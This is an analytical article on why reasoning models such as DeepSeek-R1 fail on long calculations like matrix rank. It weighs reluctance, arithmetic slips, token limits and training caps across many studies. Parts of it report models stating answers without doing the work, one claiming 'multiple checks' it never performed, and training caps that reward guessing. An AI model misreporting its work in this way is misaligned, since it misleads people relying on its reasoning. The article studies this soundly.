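This could create the whole trend. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 solves 95 of 100 three-row problems, often by noticing that one row is a multiple of another, and computation makes up only 40% of those successful traces. In the five failing traces it makes up 65%, perhaps because the model could not solve those matrices by inspection. The average over all 100 traces is then 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 65%, or about 41%. If nearly every trace at level 7 fails and the average there is 38%, the overall share of computation has hardly changed, but among failing traces alone it seems to fall from 65% to 38%. If the successful three-row traces instead contained more computation than the failing ones, the true fall would be larger than the one Sun and colleagues found.

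Lucky guesses also complicate the comparison. A matrix has few possible ranks, so some guesses will be right, and the sample of failures leaves those traces out. If every rank from 1 to the number of rows is equally likely, a blind guess is right one time in three on a three-row matrix and one time in nine on a nine-row matrix. A larger share of guesses therefore ends up in the sample when the matrix is large, even if the model guesses equally often at both sizes.

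In the invented example in the table below, a model guesses on 20 out of 100 problems and calculates on the other 80, whatever the size of the matrix. In the middle column, 5% of attempts to calculate fail on both three-row and nine-row matrices. In the last column, half of the attempts to calculate fail.

| | 3 rows | 9 rows, calculation equally reliable | 9 rows, calculation less reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
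| Wrong answers from 20 guesses | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong answers from 80 calculations | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Guesses as a share of wrong answers | 76% | 82% | 31% |

The loss of lucky guesses from the sample raises the share of guesses only slightly, from 76% to 82%, while a rise in failed calculations lowers it by much more. Looking only at wrong answers could therefore hide or exaggerate growth in guessing. The size of the error also depends on which ranks the generator produces most often and how well the model guesses, since a model that has learned to expect one redundant row may do much better than chance.

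Also labelling the successful traces would remove most of this uncertainty. OMEGA's determinant problems would provide another check. They use matrices of the same sizes and can also be solved by elimination, but a determinant can take so many values that a blind guess would almost never be right. If the share of computation also fell in those traces, lucky guesses could not explain the drop.

### How far the result extends

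The result comes from one model, one family of problems and one labeller. Matrix rank has only a few possible values, so a model can easily produce a plausible answer without calculating it. Another OMEGA generator requires inverting a nine-row matrix and adding up the entries, which leaves no short list of answers to choose from. On that problem, a model might calculate for longer or give up in a different way.

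Sun and colleagues first published OMEGA in June 2025. In the version they published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they moved the analysis of traces from the main text to an appendix. The percentages for matrix rank and the "reluctance" interpretation did not change. The new version adds no labelled traces from other models, and the differences over levels and tokens remain.

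DeepSeek-R1 is nearly two years old, and much stronger models now exist. The 65% and 40% figures should not be taken as estimates for those models, because a model that handles nine-row matrices reliably would have few failing traces at these levels. Researchers would need larger matrices to find its failures. OMEGA's generators can produce them, but researchers could repeat the labelling only for models whose full traces they can read.

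## Could arithmetic errors still explain the wrong answers?

As the problems got harder, computation made up a smaller share of DeepSeek-R1's failing traces, but the remaining computation steps were more often correct. Sun and colleagues give no percentages for this rise in accuracy in their text and conclude only that arithmetic precision "may not be the only bottleneck".

Arithmetic errors could still explain the wrong answers. Elimination is a chain of calculations in which each step uses earlier results, so a model that gets nearly every step right can still get most of its answers wrong.

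### How small slips add up

Each new entry in an elimination takes one multiplication, and each row subtraction also takes one division to find the right multiple. A square matrix with *n* rows therefore takes *n*(*n*² − 1)/3 multiplications and divisions, which is 8 for three rows and 240 for nine.

If a model gets each operation right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all *N* operations right is *p* to the power *N*.

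| Rows | Multiplications and divisions | No slip, at 99% per operation | No slip, at 99.9% per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 92% | 99% |
| 4 | 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 70 | 49% | 93% |
| 7 | 112 | 32% | 89% |
| 9 | 240 | 9% | 79% |

The model's arithmetic could even improve while its answers got worse. If accuracy per operation rose from 99% on three rows to 99.5% on nine, the chance of an error-free elimination would still fall from 92% to 30%. To keep that chance at 92%, the model would have to make errors about one-thirtieth as often per operation as it did on three rows.

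These figures are only a rough guide. Slips are probably not independent, since a model that misreads a minus sign once may misread it again. The formula also does not account for corrections, and reasoning models often go back over their work.

Not every slip changes the rank, either. In OMEGA's four-row sample problem, which has rank 3, five times the first column plus twice the second equals three times the fourth. One wrong entry in the second or fourth column during the first round of subtractions breaks this relation and raises the rank to 4. A wrong entry in the third column almost always leaves the rank at 3. If a matrix starts with full rank, most single slips don't change it.

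A labelled step may also contain several operations, which favours Sun and colleagues' reading. The first row subtraction takes 3 multiplications and divisions on a three-row matrix and 9 on a nine-row one. If each operation is right 99% of the time, the shorter subtraction is right 97% of the time and the longer one 91%. We might expect per-step accuracy to fall as the matrices grew if the model's arithmetic had stayed equally good, but Sun and colleagues found that it rose.

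### Why measured accuracy can rise

Part of the explanation may be that a step checked alone can pass even though it uses a wrong number from earlier. Take the rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (1, 1, 1) again, and suppose the model works out 4 − 2 × 2 as 1:

- Row 2 minus twice row 1 gives (0, 1, 0). This is wrong, because the result should be (0, 0, 0).
- Row 3 minus row 1 gives (0, −1, −2). This is correct.
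- Adding the new row 2 to the new row 3 gives (0, 1, 0) + (0, −1, −2) = (0, 0, −2). The addition is correct, but it uses the wrong row.

Three non-zero rows remain, so the model answers 3 instead of 2. Two of its three calculations pass, for a per-step accuracy of 67%. If the same error came at the start of a nine-row elimination with 36 row subtractions, and the other 35 were correct given their inputs, per-step accuracy would be 97%, but the answer could be just as wrong.

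*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls a step like the third one an "accumulation error" because it is valid in isolation but rests on a false premise. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) faced the same problem when labelling steps as right or wrong, and discarded everything after the first mistake in each trace. Sun and colleagues don't mention doing this. Since o4-mini saw only one step at a time, it would probably have passed the third calculation if the step spelled out both rows. It could also have missed copying errors, because a line that only restates the matrix counts as "other" and gets no arithmetic check.

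The choice of traces could also push measured accuracy up. Suppose the model is 99% accurate per operation at every size, and an answer is wrong exactly when its trace contains a slip. A failing three-row trace has at least one slip in 8 operations, so accuracy in such traces averages about 87%. In failing nine-row traces, which have 240 operations, it averages about 99%. Measured accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points even though the model calculates equally well at both sizes. The three-row figure is too low because it leaves out the successful traces, which Sun and colleagues did not label and in which every operation would be correct.

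Finally, a model might stop calculating when the numbers become awkward. Imagine an elimination with ten steps in whole numbers, which the model gets right 99% of the time, followed by ten in fractions, which it gets right 80% of the time. If it does all twenty, its per-step accuracy is 89.5%. If it stops at the first fraction and states a rank, its per-step accuracy is 99%. In this case, accuracy would rise because the model stopped calculating, as Sun and colleagues suspect, but it might have stopped because its arithmetic was weak.

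Fractions do seem to cause trouble. In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026) tested ten models on matrices with three to five rows. Five of the models usually calculated determinants by cofactor expansion, which breaks a determinant into many smaller ones and avoids fractions. The researchers told these five to use elimination instead, but this barely helped on five-row matrices. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 5.3% of the problems it attempted this way. The models usually made no errors in the first two steps, then went wrong at the third or fourth, when they reached fractions that depended on earlier ones. Most of these models were not reasoning models, so DeepSeek-R1 might well cope better. Still, the results show that making a model calculate is not enough if it cannot calculate reliably.

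### Giving the model the plan

A more direct way to study slips is to remove other sources of error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, a task that required no planning and had no shortcut.

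Researchers first tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have fallen below 50% at about turn 69.

Accuracy per turn was falling. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong. OMEGA uses a similarly lenient check, but its measured accuracy rose. To find out why accuracy fell in their own test, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The model was less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models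 did better with an error-free history, but their accuracy still suffered when the history was full of mistakes.

The same researchers also tested the models on lookup and addition separately and found them nearly perfect at both over many turns. The models did worse at keeping a running total, even when the researchers gave them the numbers directly. Elimination is similar, since the solver has to keep track of a whole matrix of changing numbers.

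Reasoning greatly changed the results. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and DeepSeek-R1 more than 100. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, could not manage even four when it had to answer directly.

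An 80% success rate over 100 steps corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per step. At that rate, DeepSeek-R1 would complete the 240 operations of a nine-row elimination without an error about 59% of the time. Arithmetic errors could therefore explain many wrong answers, but not accuracy close to zero. The comparison is rough, because R1's limit was above 100 steps and multiplying fractions is harder than adding two-digit numbers.

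The finding that reasoning models are unaffected by their past mistakes may not apply to OMEGA either. Sinha and colleagues deleted the model's reasoning after each turn, so it had only its earlier answers to work from. In a matrix-rank trace, the mistakes and the later work are part of the same text. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) describes a closer test. Researchers slightly altered a correct conclusion and put it at the start of a reasoning model's trace, and the model's final accuracy dropped substantially.

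### What later experiments add

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process a list of records and number each one. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, adding 1 correctly each time. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later record, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. Counting is much easier than elimination, but the experiment distinguishes doing a step correctly from starting it with the correct number, which per-step accuracy does not.

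A model with high average accuracy can also fail often on a few very difficult steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave reasoning models the best strategy for two puzzles and asked for one move at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, o4-mini's error rate was low at every move. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places, its error rate was near zero for most moves but above 50% for some. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer barely improved accuracy on the hardest moves, because the model kept making the same mistake.

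The compounding formula can overestimate the chance of an error-free run when errors are concentrated in one hard move. If a model always gets 167 moves right and gets one other right only 10% of the time, its average accuracy is 99.5%. The formula then predicts an error-free run about 41% of the time, but the true figure is 10%. Elimination could have similarly hard steps, such as handling the first awkward fraction or deciding whether a late row is really zero.

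Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the earliest error in each of 1,156 wrong answers. On three-row matrices, 64% of these errors were mistakes in carrying out a calculation. On five-row matrices, the model had abandoned the calculation or made up a result in 47.1% of cases. This gives Sun and colleagues only limited support, because most of the outright abandonments came from eigenvalue problems, which require solving a fifth-degree equation as well as finding a determinant. The main failure the researchers name for rank at five rows still happens during the calculation, when the model forgets an earlier result as it decides whether the last rows are zero.

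### How to tell slips from abandoned calculation

To test the two explanations directly, one could replace the first wrong number in a failing trace and let the model continue. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, did something similar with 334 competition problems that a small Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. The model compared its failed solution with a correct one, found its first mistake and rewrote that step. Continuing from the rewritten step raised average success from 0.07% to 1.56% and the number of problems solved at least once from 29 to 80.

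The repair clearly helped, but more than 98% of the continuations still failed. Cutting the solution just before the mistake and letting the model try again did not help. If the mistake had been a random slip, a new attempt would often have avoided it. These mistakes seem to have come from something the model could not do, and the replacement step may have worked partly as a hint from the correct solution. When the model made repairs without access to that solution, success rose only to 0.17%.

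Matrix rank would allow a cleaner experiment, because a program can calculate the correct entry and insert it without suggesting a new idea. Researchers would also need to let the model try again from just before the slip without the correction, to separate the effect of the correction from that of a second chance. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) restarted failed competition solutions by Qwen3-4B from ten different points. In the examples shown, the model often succeeded from the early points, but success dropped sharply at some later point and stayed low. Such a drop shows where a trace went wrong. The cause could be a wrong number or the model abandoning a sound method, so researchers would still have to examine the step.

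Correcting one slip may not be enough on a large matrix. If a model is 99% accurate per operation and first slips at operation 60 of 240, it has only a 16% chance of completing the remaining 180 without another slip, even after the first is corrected. A low success rate after one correction would not rule out arithmetic errors as the cause. The program would have to correct each new slip as it appeared, much as Serval repeated the true count. The model should then finish the elimination and usually give the right rank if slips caused the failures. If it had abandoned the calculation for other reasons, it should still stop with columns left to clear and name a rank anyway.

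Researchers could count how many of the existing traces contain no wrong number before the model stops calculating, since arithmetic slips cannot explain those failures. In traces that contain a slip, they could check whether the final answer matches the number of non-zero rows in the model's faulty elimination. A match would suggest that the model got its wrong answer from that calculation.

Some traces may fit both explanations. If a model should subtract 6/3 = 2 times a row but has miscalculated the 6 as a 7, it has to subtract 7/3 times the row, and every later entry may become a fraction. It might then give up on a calculation that would have stayed simple without the error. With the 7 corrected, such a model would return to row operations and reach the right answer, which would show that the error had led it to stop.

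## Do models give up on hard problems, or lack the means to solve them?

Sun and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 was reluctant to calculate. If so, training may have taught it to avoid long calculations. But the same mix of steps would also appear if the model ran out of room to write, had no method that works on a large matrix, or guessed only after getting stuck in a calculation.

The four explanations differ in which changes should help models. The table covers three changes: raising the token limit, putting the algorithm in the prompt, and providing a calculator that does one operation at a time. A program that returned the rank would help under all four explanations, so testing it could not distinguish between them.

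| Why the model guesses | Higher token limit | Algorithm in the prompt | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has learned to avoid long work | Little change, since it leaves existing room unused | Little change, since it knows what to do | Some help, but it may still stop early |
| It runs out of room | Large improvement | Little change, unless the algorithm is shorter than its own method | Some help, since the working gets shorter |
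| It has no workable method | Some help, if it finds one in the extra room | Large improvement | Little change |
| Its calculation has failed | Some help, if it finds the error | Little change | Large improvement |

A higher limit allows a model to work longer but doesn't make it do so. If models fail because they stop too early, a setting or instruction that makes them work longer should help more than raising the limit.

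### Long puzzles with simple rules

The best-known experiments on this question are in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing their rules. The puzzles were Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks) and a river crossing. In the last, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

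Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some puzzle size. Traces grew longer with puzzle size at first, then shortened as accuracy approached zero, even though most were well below the length limit. The drop in length was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sun and colleagues also saw shorter traces on some tasks at their highest levels. A lack of room doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a model that hits a limit leaves a long, unfinished trace. A model might write less because it gives up early or because it lacks a method for solving the puzzle.

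Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate these two possibilities by putting an algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. For Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models did not fail because they lacked a method. The Checkers Jumping result is weaker evidence, because the algorithm in that prompt tries each legal move in turn and backs out of dead ends. A model following it would still have to search at length before it could write down the answer.

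A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 255 for eight. With eight discs, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50. If a model made one error every 45 moves whatever the size of the tower, it would complete the 31 moves for five discs about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always completed them, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger tower. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve discs, though it had got past move 100 with ten. A constant error rate cannot explain this pattern, and neither can the randomness with which models normally choose each token. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely one, it failed completely at eight discs, where it had previously succeeded 18.2% of the time.

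### Which objections hold

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of this comment, and Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Some of the comment's points are still correct.

Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these attempts as failures. Their revised paper leaves out those sizes and notes that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three.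 The 100-pair puzzle takes up to 200 moves, but it can be solved by repeating one pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back. The model could therefore write out a long solution when the steps were repetitive, which is evidence against a general reluctance to write long answers.

Lawsen's objection about output limits applies only to the largest towers. At about 10 tokens per move, twelve discs need 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, which is over the limit. The revised paper drops towers of more than twelve discs. But most models failed before nine discs, and a list of moves for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that models choose to cut their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also accepts that, on large towers, models often skip the intermediate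 positions and go straight to the list of moves.

Lawsen offers these observations in the models' defence, but they are fairly direct evidence of reluctance, since the model seems to know the rule and does not apply it in full. Skipping the intermediate positions could also explain why errors came so early. Lawsen does not report how often either behaviour occurred.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the effect of output length by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. It still failed from about eight discs onwards. The number of tokens per request first rose and then fell as the tower grew, as in the Apple experiments. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs onwards, but they did not stop. They kept making legal moves back and forth, using many tokens without getting closer to a solution.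 The tendency to give up therefore seems to depend on the set-up as well as the model.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) argues that a model writing a whole solution at once can draw on solutions it memorised in training, and that playing move by move prevents this. Asking for a few moves at a time may therefore change the causes of failure as well as the length of the output.

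Lawsen's last main point is that models can write a program that solves the puzzle. Several wrote a correct one for fifteen discs in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar argument, which The Decoder quotes. Chan saw the shorter traces as "evidence of good judgment", because working out thousands of moves by hand can easily lead to mistakes.

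The programs show that the models knew a method, but the Tower of Hanoi program is a textbook example, and a model can reproduce it without being able to carry it out by hand. Chan's description would fit a model that offered the program instead of the moves, or admitted that it had not worked them out. It does not fit a model that submits a wrong list of moves as its answer, or names a rank after abandoning an elimination.

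In the move-by-move experiment by Pushkin and Abbé, the failures came from unreliable execution, and some could be corrected without a better model or a calculator. o4-mini was given the strategy and didn't have to write a long output, yet it still failed at Checkers Jumping with more than 11 pieces a side (11 a side takes 143 moves). Then, whenever repeated answers to the same request disagreed, the researchers asked for eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions and pooled the predictions. With this change, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces a side, which takes 195 moves. Which moves were hard also varied between models.

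### Was there room to calculate?

Sun and colleagues also estimated whether their models had enough tokens to solve a level 6 letter-distribution problem, which asks how many ways there are to put 14 letters of five kinds into five boxes that hold 2, 2, 2, 5 and 3 letters. They wrote a program that takes one kind of letter at a time, tries every way of spreading it over the remaining spaces, and stores results for reuse. The program made 1,059 search calls. They assumed that a model would need 20 tokens for each call, so the problem would take 1,059 × 20 = 21,180 tokens. Similar problems at this level averaged 1,284 calls, or about 25,700 tokens.

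They compared this with each model's context window, the total amount of text it can handle at once. The smallest was 128,000 tokens, which leaves a generous 120 or so tokens per call. But the limit on what a model may write in one answer can be lower, and a limit like the 64,000 tokens in the Apple experiments leaves only about 60 per call. The estimate also describes a program that has the right method from the start and never makes a mistake. A model has to find a method, keep its place in the search and check its work, and DeepSeek-R1's failing traces contain many false starts.

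Sun and colleagues did not make this estimate for matrix rank, the only problem on which they labelled steps. If each multiplication or division takes roughly 20 tokens, the 240 in a nine-row elimination would take about 4,800 tokens, and the 572 in a twelve-row elimination about 11,440. The model would need more than this because it has to copy out the matrix and the fractions grow, but even five times the twelve-row figure would fit within 64,000 tokens. Lack of room is therefore unlikely to be the main reason DeepSeek-R1 turned to conjecture.

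A limit applied during training could still encourage guessing. When Sun and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OMEGA problems, they capped responses at 6,336 tokens and scored any unfinished response as zero. A blind guess at the rank is sometimes right, so on average it would score higher than an elimination that runs past the cap. Training would then favour guessing on problems that are too long for the cap, and the model might keep guessing even when it is later allowed longer responses.

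The model would have learned this reluctance even though nobody set out to discourage long work. It is unclear whether anything similar happened to DeepSeek-R1. Researchers could test for this effect by training two copies of a model that differ only in the cap, or only in a penalty on length. They could then give both copies the same output limit and compare how many columns each completes before it answers.

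### Do models register difficulty?

A model can selectively give up on hard problems only if something inside it responds to difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these activations whether the model would solve the problem. They scored the probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen solved problem above a randomly chosen unsolved one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

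For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the probe scored 0.78 on mathematics problems at the low effort setting, while a classifier given only the words of the question scored 0.68. At the high setting, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's score fell to 0.64. A more complex probe scored 0.76 at that setting. The model's activations therefore carry some information from the outset about whether it will succeed, but this information is harder to extract with a simple probe when the model is going to reason at length.

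The same researchers used ratings of how hard competition problems were for school students, based on the students' results. Probes predicted these ratings more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rate. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer traces on problems that students found harder, even when it could solve them easily.

This does not look like a general tendency to avoid long work. But the model could solve most of these problems, so we learn little from them about what happens where traces start to shorten. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it to decide how long to work, researchers would have to alter the signal and see whether the trace changed.

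### Persisting without progress

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found that reasoning models wrote longer traces when they failed than when they succeeded. If they gave up on problems they could not solve, their failing traces should be shorter. The paper compared people with six open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another. Puzzles that took people longer tended to produce longer traces from the models. On the same puzzle, the models wrote about a quarter more on attempts that failed, while people spent about a quarter longer on attempts that succeeded.

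The wrong traces also contained more hedging. After adjusting for the model, the puzzle and trace length, Wang counted 0.43 more expressions such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters, or about nine more in a trace of 20,000 characters. Some of the people who failed had kept working on the puzzle rather than giving up quickly. The slowest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 79 changes to the grid, compared with 16 in the fastest quarter.

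These results count against reluctance if reluctance means stopping early. They are compatible with what Sun and colleagues described, since second thoughts can lengthen a trace without adding calculation. However, "wait" can also introduce a correction or a useful check, so hedging is not the same as guesswork.

The comparison has other limits. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the data cannot show that a particular model writes more when it is going to fail. The pattern was similar on a set of intuitive-reasoning questions but less clear on a relational-reasoning task, where each model made only five to eight errors and the direction of the difference depended on the analysis. Wang also left out an arithmetic task because the models made almost no mistakes on it, so the study does not include the kind of work that DeepSeek-R1 supposedly avoided.

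Wang explains the difference between people and models using the value of further work, which is the expected improvement in the answer minus the effort needed to get it. A solver should continue while this value is positive. A model might persist because further work still seems likely to help, or because training rewarded long responses for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

The same calculation shows that guessing can be sensible. At 99% accuracy per operation, the chance of an error-free nine-row elimination is 9%, slightly below the 11% chance that a blind guess is right if all ranks are equally likely. Some slips don't change the answer, so elimination succeeds somewhat more often than this, but it takes thousands of tokens. At 99.9% accuracy, guessing makes no sense. A model that learned to guess when its accuracy was 99% could look reluctant to calculate when its real problem is unreliable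 arithmetic. Better arithmetic might then lead it to calculate more, though perhaps only after more training, since the habit of guessing could persist after its arithmetic improves.

### Making the model work longer

Most reasoning models now have an effort setting, which allows a fairly direct test of whether they fail because they do too little work. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B from low to medium effort, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 91.4%, so too little work did cause some of its failures at the low setting. Going from medium to high added only 0.6 percentage points. On programming problems, accuracy rose from 77% at low effort to 79% at high. Wang also cites a 2026 study by Vankov and colleagues, who found that more effort made little difference to accuracy on five of six tasks. In the Apple experiments, o3-mini's accuracy collapsed at both medium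 and high effort.

All 32 of the model's attempts at a level 6 letter-distribution problem failed. If the model stopped early only some of the time and could solve the problem when it continued, a few attempts should have succeeded. So either it stops early on these problems every time, or it cannot solve them even when it continues.

Telling a model to calculate has not helped much either. When Agarwal and colleagues told models to use elimination, accuracy barely rose. But the instruction changed the models' method as well as how much work they did, and most of the models were not reasoning models.

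External checks can help more. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models could make moves on a puzzle, check the board for broken rules and correct themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 28.6% of 84 puzzles in a single answer and 33.3% with these checks, while models without such reasoning gained up to 30 percentage points. These gains suggest that some failures come from mistakes the model could correct if a check flagged them. But the checks also broke the work into shorter pieces, which might help a model that would otherwise give up.

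These experiments measure accuracy but not how much calculation the extra effort produced. Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random to repeated attempts at the same problem, so that any difference in accuracy must come from the budget. For matrix rank, researchers could also count the columns the model clears at each budget, with and without a calculator. They could add a condition that requires the model to finish the elimination before naming a rank. If the model had been stopping early, it would clear more columns and get more ranks right under that requirement, even without the calculator. If its arithmetic were unreliable, it would clear the columns but still get the rank wrong until it had the calculator.

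## Do other studies of failing traces find guessing?

Several researchers have classified whole failing traces by what went wrong, instead of labelling each step as Sun and colleagues did. Reading the whole trace lets a labeller check whether the answer follows from the work, so these studies come closer to measuring how often models guess. They find guesses, but how many depends heavily on the task. Answers without visible support are common in a study of counting tasks, while ordinary mistakes outnumber guesses in studies of simulated code and school word problems.

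### Counting identical letters

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave models a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items it held. They tried every length in turn, starting from one item, and accepted only the exact number. They tested 205 models, some both with and without reasoning. A model's limit is the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. Every model with a clear result had a limit. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

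Accuracy drops abruptly at the limit. Claude Fable 5, for example, was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items but at most 20% of the time at 345. As with matrix rank, the method stays the same as the problem gets harder.

Dai and Fan then retrieved stored traces from 117 tests with reasoning switched on. They took up to 16 traces from each test and classified all 697 that ended in a wrong answer or no answer. A language model helped classify them by a fixed set of rules. In 434 of them (62%), the visible reasoning did not lead to the number the model returned. Some of the missing work may have been in the original traces, because some companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning.

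The researchers also sorted the 697 traces into four groups by how they failed. In 104, the answer had no real connection to the work. In 57 of these, the model named a number before it had counted anything, and every later check agreed with that number. Such agreement is weak evidence, because the model writes each check with the number already in its context. In the other 47, the model described a method but didn't carry it out. One model, given 37 items, answered 36 and wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", but its trace contained no counting.

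In the largest group, with 247 traces, the model did count, but it counted its own text. It copied out the items or wrote a numbered list, then reported where that list ended. In 96 traces the list ran past the true total, including one that reached 1,000 before the model wrote, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." In 125 the list stopped at a round number. In the other 26, the model miscopied the string and counted the copy.

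In another 151 traces, the model tried to count but made a mistake. In 95 of them, it divided the string into blocks and got the size of the last block wrong. In the other 56, it applied a valid rule to a number it had never measured, such as adding one to the number of commas to get the number of items without having counted the commas.

In 140 of the remaining 195 traces, the model recounted until it ran out of tokens, sometimes after reaching the right number and abandoning it. In the other 55, it worked out a number but didn't state it properly in its reply.

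### How many of these were guesses?

The 62% figure is probably too high, because it includes incomplete traces, and a model that runs out of tokens hasn't guessed. If all 195 traces in the last group are among the 434, that leaves 239 traces, or 34% of the failures, in which the model's answer lacked visible support for some other reason. The share of guesses is therefore likely between a third and three-fifths, if the summaries did not hide much work.

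Sun and colleagues' labels would probably miss many of these guesses. Each step in a numbered list is explicit, numeric and correct, so a labeller might well count most of the list as computation. But 125 of the traces were lists that stopped at 100 only because it is a round number, and so ended in a guess.

Several models also wrote the same kind of trace below and above their limit, so a reader could not have told from the text that a model had started to fail. Dai and Fan give one total for all string lengths, so their study does not show whether guessing became more common as length increased.

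Even among the 80 correct answers beyond a model's limit, 30 came from traces that showed no completed count. One model with a limit of 132 stopped counting at 93 and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count," which was correct. Dai and Fan take this as a sign that the model had the total available without counting in its trace.

Luck could explain some of the 30. A model that can estimate the total to within ten items either way has 21 numbers to choose from, so it would guess correctly about once in 21 attempts, which adds up to quite a few right answers over several hundred attempts. Rerunning the model many times from the same point, as in the experiments in the next section, would help separate lucky guesses from answers the model reliably produces.

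Wrong answers can also contain more information than a blind guess. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers on problems beyond its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit was usually right. The model seems to have kept most of the count but lost 100 along the way.

### When writing things down helps

Reasoning did little to improve counting overall. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in the counting limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning. Sixteen models ran out of tokens before reaching a clear limit. When Dai and Fan raised the cap for these models from 8,192 tokens to 32,768, the median change across all 77 rose to one item, but ten of the sixteen still did not reach a clear limit.

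Some models differed greatly from the median. DeepSeek-V3.1 could count only 15 items without reasoning but at least 84 with reasoning and the higher cap. Under the original cap, the limit rose by more than half for seven of the 77 models and fell by more than a third for two.

Beyond the limit, failing traces were typically longer than correct ones, so the models did not generally fail because they wrote too little. The median length was about 2,100 tokens for correct traces, about 2,700 for traces with a wrong number, and about 6,400 for traces with no number. Wang also found longer traces among failures on visual puzzles.

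Three models also did other long tasks, which shows that length alone was not the obstacle. The tasks were to follow a chain of words in which each word pointed to the next, keep a running total, and track the state of a simple machine. Claude Sonnet 5, which could count only 89 items, followed a chain of 299 links. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a counting limit of 115, tracked 320 changes of the machine's state, the most that Dai and Fan tried. The evidence from Gemini 3.7 Flash is weaker, because its counting limit of 352 was higher than any load in these three tasks.

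Dai and Fan attribute the contrast to whether a model can connect what it writes to a place in the problem. If the model writes that "river" points to "chair", it can find "chair" in the question and continue from there. If it writes that it has counted 57 letters, the number doesn't show where it stopped, because nothing in the question distinguishes the 57th letter from the 58th.

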